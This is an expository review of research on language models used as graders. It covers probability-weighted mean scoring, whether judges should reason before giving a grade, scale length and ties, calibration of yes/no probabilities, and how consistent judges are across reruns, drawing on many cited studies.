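*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed mean reading to fix two problems that arose when language models graded summaries and chatbot replies. On some tasks, one score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, had most of the probability, so the printed grades hardly varied. The models also printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which led to many ties.

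G-Eval's judge had to fill in a form with "scores ONLY". The prompt included a list of evaluation steps, which a model had written in advance and which the paper calls a chain of thought. But the steps were the same for every summary, and the judge wrote nothing about a summary before grading it. In that respect, G-Eval was closer to a verdict-only design than to a reason-first one.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's gain was much smaller, from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's interface did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it grade each summary 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

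Kendall's tau gave the opposite result for GPT-4, at 0.446 without the probabilities and 0.418 with them. The paper attributes this to ties, because its calculation counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement. A judge could therefore improve its tau by giving the same score to both items in difficult pairs. An evaluator comparing the two readings needs a measure that penalizes ties, or top-token reading will look better than it is.

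*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses the method. GPT-4o rates, from 0 to 100, how well a model's response respects human values. If GPT-4o puts 60% of the probability on 30 and 40% on 40, the recorded score is 34.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. In most of the usable runs, the probability-weighted mean score agreed with human ratings better than the most probable score did. No scale was reliably best, and each came first in at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the earlier conflicting findings on numeric ranges, and it suggests that using the mean is a safer improvement than changing the range.

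The same researchers trained a program to combine the grades of several judges and varied its inputs. Its rank correlation with people's judgments was 0.263 with only the top scores, 0.310 with only the means, and 0.367 with both. Adding further details of the probabilities, such as their spread, raised it only to 0.378, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### What happened when judges stopped reasoning

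Wang and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and varied both how the score was read and whether the judge wrote out its reasoning before grading. The test items came from RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses with a known better one, and from MT-Bench, for which people compared answers to open-ended requests. In the scoring experiments, the judge graded each response separately from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the better response got the higher score. In other experiments, the judge saw both responses and chose between them.

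The mean of the judge's score distribution did better than its most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When the researchers used the mean, removing the reasoning helped in 30 of 40 scoring cases, although many evaluators include reasoning in the hope of better grades. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench shows how reasoning interacts with the choice between the mean and the most likely score.

| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring from 1 to 9 | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Change |
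|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 69.6% | 72.2% | +2.6 |
| Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% | +6.6 |
| Advantage of the mean | 3.1 | 7.1 | |

Switching from the usual design, in which the judge reasons and then prints a score, to a verdict-only prompt scored by the mean of the judge's score probabilities raised accuracy by 9.7 points. Looking only at the printed grades would have revealed the 2.6-point gain but not this larger one. The switch also reduced the computation per judgement, because the judge had to produce only a score.

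The result has exceptions. When GPT-4o's score was taken from its top token, it did slightly worse on RewardBench without reasoning (84.0%) than with it (85.1%). This experiment therefore gives no reason to forbid reasoning when an evaluator can see only a strong judge's printed grade. The small models also did much worse without reasoning when they had to choose between two responses. One possible explanation is that the model must assess and compare both responses before its first token, which may be too much for a small model, whereas scoring involves only one response at a time.

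These tests measure how well a judge orders answers, not how harshly it grades them, so they support using the mean of its score probabilities to rank systems or pick the best of several answers. They don't show that a mean of 6.2 out of 9 matches the grade a person would give, or where to set a pass mark. The judges tested are also older than the models that now reason by default.

### How a rationale narrows the spread

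Wang and colleagues propose that a written rationale commits the judge to one line of argument. Before writing, the judge can assign some probability to a score of 2, because the Hulse answer omits a laureate, and some to a 4, because the discovery is right. Once it has written that the answer omits Taylor, most of the probability moves to the low scores. For GPT-4o, the average spread of the score probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

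When nearly all the probability is on one score, the mean is almost the same as the top token, so using the mean gains little. This explains the last row of the Llama table, where the mean's advantage is more than twice as large without reasoning.

Reasoning need not remove the judge's uncertainty. It may only move the uncertainty from the score to the choice of rationale. Suppose that on half of its runs the judge writes about the missing laureate and then puts 0.95 on a 2 and 0.05 on a 3. On the other half it writes about the correct discovery and puts 0.95 on a 4 and 0.05 on a 3. Each run looks almost certain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet the runs disagree by about two points. A standard identity splits the total variance into these two parts:

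variance over all runs = average variance within a run + variance of the run means

In this example, 0.95 = 0.05 + 0.90, and the probabilities from a single run show only the 0.05.

If reasoning moves the judge from uncertainty to the right grade, the score probabilities should narrow. Narrowing is harmful only when it goes further than the judge's accuracy justifies. Accuracy fell in most of the scoring cases, which suggests that this often happened.

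Narrowing also can't be the whole explanation, because Llama improved without reasoning even under top-token reading, which doesn't use the spread. A small model may write poor rationales and then follow them, which would lower its accuracy however the evaluator reads the score.

### Why a longer scale doesn't remove ties

An evaluator who cannot see the probabilities might try to get finer grades by using a longer scale. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 9-point scale with a 99-point one. The table shows how often the two responses in a pair got the same top-token score.

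| Judge | With reasoning, 9 points | With reasoning, 99 points | Without reasoning, 9 points | Without reasoning, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 24% |

If the two scores in each pair were unrelated and spread evenly over the scale, moving from 9 points to 99 would cut ties from 11% to 1%. Where ties did fall, they fell by about a third, and GPT-4o without reasoning tied more often on the 99-point scale. One cause is that the judges favour multiples of 5. A judge that used only these would have 19 grades on the 99-point scale, and if it mostly gave a few of them, such as 75, 80 and 85, it would have fewer useful grades than on a 9-point scale.

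Without reasoning, both judges gave tied scores more often on either scale. Top-token reading works poorly with a verdict-only prompt in this respect, because it discards probabilities that may separate two close answers. Mean reading uses those probabilities, so it can separate a response that the judge places mostly at 80 from one that it splits between 80 and 85.

On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o did worse without reasoning even when the researchers took the mean of its score distribution, the reverse of the usual result on a 9-point scale. This may be partly because they could see only the 20 most probable tokens, which are enough to cover every score from 1 to 9 but may miss part of the distribution on a 99-point scale. Taking the mean on a short scale avoids this problem and can still give fine distinctions.

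### What a 0.6 probability of "yes" means

With a binary judge, mean reading produces numbers that look like partial credit. A 0.6 probability of "yes" is about whether the answer passes, not how much of it is correct. For example, a system asked for Jupiter's four Galilean moons might give either of the answers below, shown with invented probabilities. One of them refers to Europa by its catalogue designation, Jupiter II.

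| Answer | Share of moons right | P(yes) if a pass needs all four | P(yes) if a pass needs two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io, Ganymede and Callisto | 75% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Io, Jupiter II, Ganymede and Callisto | 100% | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The first answer is three-quarters right, but its probability is close to 0 under the strict rule and close to 1 under the lenient one, so the judge has little uncertainty in either case. The second answer is entirely right, and its 0.60 reflects the judge's uncertainty about whether Jupiter II is Europa. A partly correct answer can also get 0.6 when the prompt doesn't specify how much an omission matters and the judge could score it either way, so the number alone doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from an unclear scoring rule.

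Such a probability can be accurate in the sense of being calibrated. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the usual calibration test for a classifier that grades answers, which is to sort the answers into bins by predicted probability and check what share of each bin is correct. The paper reports that its own grader was already reasonably calibrated and became almost perfectly so after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 1.75. In a two-way choice, this turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.78. Even with perfect calibration, a probability of 0.6 means that about 60 of every 100 such answers are correct, not that each answer is 60% correct.

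To support the second reading, an evaluator has to change what the judge is predicting. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives each answer a true grade between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and treats the confidence score as a prediction of that grade. An evaluator who wants partial credit would need human grades of the same kind for comparison. The judge could also predict the share of people who would say "yes". Judges don't match this share automatically either. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that aligns a judge's score probabilities with the spread of human ratings.

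Raw probabilities from language models can also depend on the answer labels. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) tested this by asking models whether statements were true, first with A for "true" and B for "false", then with the letters swapped. The probability of the same answer changed so much that the paper randomized the letters in all its experiments. A judge's probability of 0.6 may therefore partly reflect a preference for one token over another.

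The probability can still rank answers, because ranking needs only the order. A judge that gives one answer 0.6 when it should give 0.9 still ranks it correctly above an answer it gives 0.5, provided the second answer should get less than 0.9. In the graded response model, the probability of "yes" rises steadily with quality as long as the threshold and the discrimination stay the same. This condition roughly holds when comparing two answers to one question under one prompt. It may not hold across questions, because a 0.6 on a strict criterion can reflect a better answer than a 0.9 on a lenient one.

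In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They used the normalised probability of "yes" to choose which solutions to send for review. They describe the printed verdict as a one-bit version of this score. If a judge prints "no" for 120 answers and a person has time to check only 50, the person can use the probabilities to rank the 120, since the printed verdicts are all the same.

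Ranking solutions by the probability of "yes" was useful but left many errors uncaught. Gulati and Wunder compared it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations during the same judgement. When only 5% of solutions could be reviewed, the probe caught a larger share of the errors for every model on both sets of problems, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4). The model's activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the probability of "yes". However, the probe needs labelled solutions from the same kind of task, and it became less accurate when the researchers applied it to the other set of problems.

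They also show that AUROC, an overall ranking score, can mislead here because it in effect averages over every possible amount of review, from none of the answers to all of them. For one model on school mathematics, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between the probe and the probability of "yes", yet when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

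Sometimes a judge's token probabilities even put answers in the wrong order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on whether response A was better than response B in 490 pairs. A was better only 36% of the time where its token probability averaged 0.69, but 57% of the time where it averaged 0.31. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves the order unchanged. Asking the judge to state a probability in its reply instead reduced the average error across bins from 0.27 to 0.12. These figures come from a pairwise task and don't carry over directly to yes-or-no grading, but they are a reason to check the ranking on labelled answers before relying on it.

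### Judges that think before grading

Taking the mean of the score probabilities is hardest with the judges that evaluators now have most reason to choose. When a judge reasons visibly before scoring, the evaluator first has to find the score token, since the rationale may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests judges on tasks with images, searches for the word "Score" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any missing score.

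Even a full set of score probabilities may provide little information after a long chain of thought. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that once a thinking model has finished reasoning, its probabilities are "sharply peaked" on one rating. Weighting the ratings by their probabilities added little. They instead ran the judge several times on each item and counted the results, which captures variation between rationales that a single run misses.

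How the evaluator combines the runs matters. Their judges compared two responses and could declare a tie. A majority vote treats a split of five to four the same as a unanimous nine to nothing, so it throws away the strength of the evidence, much as top-token reading does. Dadkhahi and colleagues replace the vote with a margin:

margin = ½ × log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

The five-to-four split gives 0.09 and the unanimous result gives 1.15. A second quantity is how often the judge declared a tie. The researchers then fit a small model on about 5% of the items, for which they had the right answers, to learn how these counts relate to the truth.

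The difference was large on the factuality questions of RewardBench 2. More than half of these pairs were true ties, but a majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs declared a tie in only about 6% of them. Going from 4 runs to 12 raised the majority vote's average error from 0.615 to 0.647, on a scale where mistaking a tie for a win counts as 1 and picking the wrong winner counts as 2. The fitted model's error fell from 0.487 to 0.451. On most tasks, accuracy levelled off at about 12 runs.

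For pointwise grading, the equivalent of mean reading is to average the printed scores or count the share of runs that end in "yes". This works when a provider hides the probabilities, but it is coarse and expensive. If a judge would say "yes" on 60% of all possible runs, the share in a sample of 12 has a standard error of 0.14, too large to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 runs, each with its own reasoning. If the judge gives only a verdict and its probabilities are visible, one token is enough to read its probability of "yes", though this may differ from the share of "yes" verdicts after reasoning.

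Asking the judge to state its confidence takes less compute, but the results vary. Stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities on the 490 pairs, and they ranked answers very well in the FactForm experiment. But Dadkhahi and colleagues found that their judges almost always stated high confidence, so those statements gave little basis for ranking answers.

Evaluators who run the judge themselves can use a probe instead. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe on the hidden states of reasoning judges. The probe's estimates were better calibrated than both stated confidence and repeated sampling, with about a tenth of the computation. But the method needs the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work on a judge available only through a provider's interface.

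## Agreement with human grades with and without reasoning

Most evaluators see only a judge's final grades, so they need to know whether reasoning brings those grades closer to human grades. Experiments have given conflicting results, and researchers have two main hypotheses about what reasoning does.

One explanation is that reasoning lets the judge check things it cannot check in a single pass. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that if n² is even, where n is a whole number, then n is even. A system answers, "If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k², which is even." The algebra is right, but the answer proves the converse. To notice this, a grader has to compare what the problem asks with what the answer shows. Unlike a verdict-only judge, a reason-first judge can write "the answer assumes that n is even, which it had to prove" before it grades.

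The rival hypothesis is that reasoning adds noise or merely justifies a first impression. Noise makes grades vary with whichever feature of the answer the judge happens to write about. A judge that justifies its first impression gives much the same grade as it would without reasoning, but uses more compute.

Noise in a judge's grades lowers their correlation with human grades by a predictable amount. Suppose a judge's average grades over many runs correlate 0.50 with human grades, and reasoning adds random error to each run, with a quarter of the variance of those averages. The correlation for a single run is then 0.50 / √1.25, or 0.45. Averaging 20 runs divides the variance of the error by 20 and raises the correlation to almost 0.50. Averaging many runs in an experiment can therefore hide noise that would affect an evaluator who runs the judge once.

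The hypotheses make these predictions for three kinds of grading:

| What the judge grades | If reasoning allows checking | If reasoning adds noise or justifies an impression |
|---|---|---|
| A short factual answer, with a reference answer | Little change, because one pass is enough | Little change, or a small loss when the judge raises irrelevant objections |
| A mathematical proof | A clear gain, mostly from catching errors in plausible proofs | No gain, and perhaps less consistent grades |
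| The style of a summary | Little change, because there are no steps to check | A loss if the judge fixes on one feature where people weigh several |

Proofs are the best test, since the two hypotheses lead to nearly the same predictions for easy factual answers. Both could also be right about the same judge on different tasks.

### The early case for explanations

An influential early experiment found that verdict-only scores agreed less with human ratings than scores given with an explanation. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chat replies from Topical-Chat. People had rated each text on four qualities, such as the coherence of a summary or the naturalness of a reply. The table gives the correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and the human ratings, averaged over the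 four qualities.

| Prompt | Summaries | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| No restriction on the output | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Chiang and Lee recommended always asking the model to explain or analyse when it rates. But the third row suggests that the judge's analysis is not the main reason for the gain. The score-first prompt, whose scores cannot draw on the explanation, achieved 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement on summaries and 0.10 of the 0.16 on chat replies, so the analysis can account for at most the remaining 0.03 and 0.06. On summaries, scoring first and analysing first both reached 0.36 by Kendall's tau.

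GPT-3.5 mostly replied to the unrestricted prompt with a bare number, just as it did to the number-only prompt, but its ratings under the unrestricted prompt correlated better with people's on seven of the eight qualities. The two prompts also differed in wording. The number-only prompt ended with the name of the quality and "(score only)", while the unrestricted prompt asked a full question and restated the scale. This also suggests that part of the apparent benefit of explanations may come from replacing a poor prompt.

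Chiang and Lee offer another explanation for the score-first result. They suggest that a model that must explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to people's are easier to explain. They did not test this idea.

Each rating in the experiment was the average of 20 runs. Averaging would have removed most of any noise that the explanations added, so the table favours explanations more than a single-run comparison might. It also helped the number-only prompt, at least when the scores varied between runs. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlations for G-Eval's number-only prompt fell sharply, while those for the prompts with explanations hardly changed. At a low temperature, the 20 bare scores are often identical, and averaging them then gives little more information than the most probable score alone.

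Adding general evaluation steps to the prompt, as G-Eval does, was a poor substitute for an explanation of the particular answer. When the judge output only a number, the steps improved agreement on three qualities of summaries and reduced it on the fourth. For chat replies, they made no significant difference to agreement on three qualities, and agreement on the fourth, whether the reply used the supplied facts, fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Chiang and Lee note that such steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

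The experiment used one model, now more than three years old, and mostly concerned style. Later work on other models and tasks has not supported a general rule that judges should explain their grades.

### Scores that come before the explanation

A newer study, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), found that its judge agreed more with human grades when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation instead of after it. The study compared ways of steering a model towards or away from a topic, and the judge, the open model OLMo2-32B, rated the resulting texts 0, 1 or 2. Putting the score first also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

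A ten-token limit leaves room for little more than the rating, so the judge writes almost no explanation, even though the prompt permits one after the score. An evaluator can get any benefit of a score-first prompt without generating the explanation.

The paper gives no agreement figures for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For the score-first judge, it reports agreement using a form of kappa that counts a two-point disagreement as twice as bad as a one-point one. Kappa was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for whether a text was about the required concept, 0.62 for fluency, and 0.46 for whether the text followed its instruction. Agreement between people averaged 0.82 on a small shared sample.

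The low figure for following instructions comes largely from one kind of mistake. In 176 of about 1,200 cases, a person gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these texts elaborated on the instruction instead of carrying it out. Given the prompt "Explain a belief", for example, a model defined the word "belief". The judge had been instructed to give such texts a 1. Applying that rule means comparing what the prompt asked for with what the text does, as a grader must also do to notice that a proof proves the converse of the statement. Reasoning might help with this comparison, but Macocco and colleagues do not report whether the explanation-first judge caught more of these cases.

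The finding is consistent with the earlier result on medical and scientific answers, where score-first prompts were most often the most accurate. Neither result shows that explaining before scoring is useless. Detecting a topic or an insult takes little checking, so both hypotheses predict that an explanation would add little to those tasks.

### Three ways to remove reasoning

The experiments by Chiang and Lee and by Macocco and colleagues changed only the prompt. Other experiments switch off thinking mode or replace the judge with a model that was never trained in long reasoning. These three comparisons measure different things, though reports often describe them all as "with and without reasoning".

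| What the experimenter does | What the judge may still do | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an explanation in the prompt | Think before replying, if it is a thinking model | The wording of the prompt |
| Switches thinking mode off | Write reasons in its reply, unless the prompt forbids that too | Little else, since the model is the same |
| Uses a model without reasoning training | Write reasons in its reply | Everything that the training altered, including how the model scores |

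GPT-3.5 has no thinking mode, so the number-only prompt removed all of its written reasoning. Current models may ignore such an instruction, as *Thinking Inertia* (2026) also reports. In that paper, two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, labelled about 573,000 outputs according to whether they contained explicit reasoning, and agreed on 97.3% of them. Evaluators could use the same check to find out whether their judges wrote out reasoning when told not to.

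Lowering a model's reasoning effort is a smaller change than any of these, because the judge still reasons. If lowering it doesn't affect agreement with human grades, the judge may need less reasoning than it was doing, but may still need some.

### Factual answers and mathematics

Extra reasoning seems to add little when the judge has a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten reasoning models 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, along with the correct answers, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. Average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing the reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accept an answer. Comparing a final answer with a reference usually isn't very hard, even when the question is. Detailed instructions in the prompt, by contrast, lowered leniency by 28.9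 percentage points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's method of establishing the correct verdicts somewhat inflates the accuracy figure. They tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort. If at least 90% of these gave an answer the same verdict, they counted that verdict as correct. People settled only the remaining 47 answers, so an error shared by nearly all the judges would count as a success. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 answers, so only the other 171 could show any effect of effort.

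Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, isolated the effect of thinking more cleanly by switching it on and off in the same models. They had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, choose the better of two responses on three benchmarks. Thinking helped most on mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and general knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. Larger models gained less because they already did better without thinking.

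In individual cases, thinking improved verdicts that depended on checking intermediate steps, but added nothing when the better response was obvious, as on questions of factual recall. It made verdicts worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. These cases support the checking hypothesis for mathematics and the noise hypothesis for some of the easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a program that decides, for each item, whether thinking is worthwhile.

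The gain from reasoning on mathematics may not carry over to grading with a reference answer. Without one, a judge choosing between two solutions can solve the problem itself and pick the solution that matches its result. Reasoning makes a model better at solving problems, so it would help this judge even if the judge did not check the steps in either solution, but it would not help in this way if the judge already had the answer.

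*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study of mathematics grading, tests judges on answers that need partial credit. It uses two collections of competition problems with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. The Putnam is a North American undergraduate competition, and the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The table gives the study's main findings for five judge models. The instructions are illustrations written for the proof about even squares, not quotations from the study.

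| Strategy | Illustrative instruction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | Give the grade and nothing else. | Baseline |
| Free reasoning | Think about the solution, then give a grade. | No significant change in agreement; often less consistent |
| Structured reasoning | State what the problem asks. State what the solution proves. Find the first unjustified step. Then give a grade. | Agreement at least recovered, and often better than the baseline |
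| Comparison with a reference | Compare the solution with the reference answer and give a grade. | Among the top three strategies for all five models, and the best for three |

Free reasoning did not clearly improve the grading of proofs, contrary to the checking hypothesis, and it made grades less consistent, as the noise hypothesis predicts. But written reasoning can evidently improve a grade when the prompt directs it, so the success of structured reasoning rules out the simplest version of the noise hypothesis. In the proof about even squares, a judge told only to think may discuss the elegance of the algebra, while a judge that must first state what the solution proves is more likely to notice the reversed claim.

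Structured reasoning worked best with models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1. R1 normally reasons before it replies, so it may still have reasoned in the baseline. For such models, the result may mean that a good structure helps reasoning they would do anyway.

Comparing solutions with a reference was the most dependable strategy. It replaces part of the checking with matching, which judges do well even in a single pass. But a correct proof can take a different route from the reference, so an evaluator should make sure that the judge doesn't mark such proofs down. More elaborate methods, including debates between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

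*Mixture of Graders*, a follow-up, tested 13 strategies on IMO-GradingBench and on Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, which has 500 problems and 1,000 solutions. Comparison with a reference was again the best single strategy on average, but on 76% of problems another strategy matched the human grades better. That figure is less striking than it looks, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and luck decided which came closest, a strategy other than comparison with a reference would win on 12 problems out of 13, or 92%.

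The researchers trained a small model to choose a strategy for each problem in advance, given only the problem and the reference. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy. This is better evidence that problems need different strategies, so whether a judge should reason may depend on the individual problem as well as the subject.

Outside mathematics, research has sometimes found that reasoning makes judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they were forbidden to explain their answers. Weaker models such as Qwen3-30B lost a lot of consistency, while the stronger DeepSeek-V3 held up or even improved on the harder items, perhaps because it could make the comparison in one pass without writing it out.

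### Translations and summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. The judges all received the same prompts and graded translations in three language pairs and summaries from two collections.

DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further to reason. Three of the other reasoning judges are smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's outputs. In each cell below, the reasoning model's agreement with people comes first. The translation figures are correlations averaged over the three language pairs, and the summary figures are Kendall's tau.

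| Reasoning model / counterpart | Translations | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (Eval4NLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.401 / 0.465 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.583 / 0.630 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.412 / 0.511 | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.556 / 0.624 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.397 / 0.477 | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.564 / 0.619 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 / 0.411 | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.368 / 0.488 |
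| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o mini | 0.522 / 0.444 | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.644 / 0.634 |

In the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen pairs, the reasoning model did worse in every column. OpenAI's o3-mini did clearly better than GPT-4o mini on translations and about the same on summaries. The models' training could explain much of this. R1's training concentrated on problems such as mathematics and code, which may have made the model worse at rating prose whether or not it reasons. OpenAI has not published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, and Larionov and colleagues only assume the two are comparable.

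Changing o3-mini's effort setting avoids that problem because the model stays the same. Its average correlation on translations rose from 0.458 at low effort to 0.475 at medium and 0.522 at high. On SummEval, it stayed between 0.333 and 0.337. The checking hypothesis predicts this difference. The translation prompt asks the judge to find errors and rate their severity, and a judge that searches longer can find more of them. Grading a summary's overall quality involves fewer separate checks.

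The summary results give the hypothesis less support when broken down by quality. Reasoning should help most with consistency, one of the four qualities in SummEval, because judging whether a summary agrees with the article requires checking facts. It did help R1, which reached 0.565 against 0.331 for V3, and the distilled Qwen model. But both distilled Llama models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, and o3-mini reached about 0.24 against GPT-4o mini's 0.43. On relevance, meaning whether the summary picks out the important content, the reasoning model did worse in all five pairs.

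The translation test also did not compare reasoning with a bare verdict, because its prompt made every judge list errors. Even the models without reasoning training therefore analysed the translation in writing. The test instead compared such written analysis with and without additional hidden or extended thinking. For R1 and its distilled versions, the additional thinking was associated with lower agreement with human grades.

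Two of R1's reasoning traces on English-to-German translations show how reasoning can help or hurt its grading. In one, R1 worked through the text phrase by phrase and found that the translation had changed "furthest south" to "further south". In the other, it found two real but minor problems of wording and structure and overestimated their severity, which would lower its agreement with human grades.

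Larionov and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning goes with smaller errors. For o3-mini at high effort, the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the size of the error was −0.118 on translations, so length accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in error. Length correlated much more strongly with the grade the model gave, at −0.474, meaning the model tended to write more about translations it rated poorly. R1's reasoning length had almost no relation to error size or grade.

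These differences had little effect on the ranking of whole translation systems. Every judge ordered between 90% and 95% of system pairs correctly, whether or not it had been trained to reason. An evaluator who only needs to rank systems therefore gains little from having the judge reason, while one who needs reliable grades for individual translations should test the particular model they plan to use.

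### Changing the scale and the reasoning together

No published experiment appears to have scored the same answers on both binary and graded scales, each with and without reasoning. Li and colleagues compared numeric scales but had the judge give only a number on each. Feng and colleagues compared binary with graded scoring but left thinking mode on throughout. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied both the scale and the reasoning effort, but on different tasks.

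*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing yes-or-no and graded scoring both with and without reasoning, but it compares ratings with pairwise choices. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to assess European companies' reports on their targets for cutting emissions. The companies had submitted these to CDP, which collects climate disclosures and publishes an "A List" of leading companies. In one design, the judge rated each report from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. In the other, the judge compared each report with 24 others, and the report's score was its expected share of wins. The researchers ran each design with no explanation and with an explanation of up to 40 words before the verdict.

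The table shows how well the scores separated A-List companies from the rest, measured by total variation distance. This distance is 0 when the two groups have identical score distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap.

| Design | No explanation | Explanation first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.442 | 0.395 | −0.048 |
| Choice between two reports | 0.472 | 0.486 | +0.013 |

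Explaining first reduced the separation by about 11% for ratings and increased it by about 3% for pairwise choices. Two other measures of separation moved in the same directions. This resembles the earlier result for small judges, which, without reasoning, were usually better at scoring single responses but worse at choosing between two.

The result measures agreement with people only loosely. CDP decides A-List status from dozens of questions, and the judge saw the answers to at most two. A company could belong on the list despite a poor answer about its targets, and a judge that correctly gave that answer a low grade would separate A-List companies from the others less well. Chuang and colleagues also give no margin of error, and the gain for pairwise choices is small enough to be chance. Choosing the better of two reports is also a different task from giving one report a yes or a no.

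*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma et al., 2026) introduces a graded judge of proofs, ProofGrader, and compares it with a simple binary judge, though the two differ in more than their scoring scale. ProofGrader combines several gradings into a score from 0 to 7, and its scores differed from experts' by 0.93 points on average. When the judges had to pick the best of 16 proofs, human graders gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14, against 2.48 for the binary judge's. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62.

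Some of that gap follows from the scale alone. If none of the 16 proofs is complete, an accurate yes-or-no judge rejects them all, which leaves no basis for choosing a proof worth 5 over one worth 1. More reasoning would not help, because every verdict would still be no. A graded judge could use the same reasoning to give the better proof a higher score.

Noise should also affect the two scales differently. Suppose reasoning randomly raises or lowers a judge's opinion by one point on a 0-to-5 scale, and an answer needs a 3 to pass. An answer that deserves a 1 gets a 0 or a 2, so its graded score changes but it still fails. An answer that deserves a 3 gets a 2 or a 4, so it wrongly fails on half of the runs. Noise from reasoning would change most graded scores but few yes-or-no verdicts if many answers are far from the pass mark. The yes-or-no judge would also become unreliable if many partly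 correct answers are close to that mark.

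## Whether the same answer gets the same grade again

An evaluator can test a judge's consistency by rerunning the same prompt, rewording it without changing its meaning or, in pairwise grading, swapping the two answers. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, measures consistency across reruns separately from consistency across answer orders, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

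Rerunning a prompt shows randomness in how the model picks its words. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which covers yes-or-no labels and 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, reports low agreement between reruns of the same prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

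Even at a temperature of 0, a judge's grades can change with the wording of the prompt. A judge might give "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar" a 3 on every run of one prompt and a 2 on every run of a slightly different one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that switching to another size or version of the same model family can also shift the grades.

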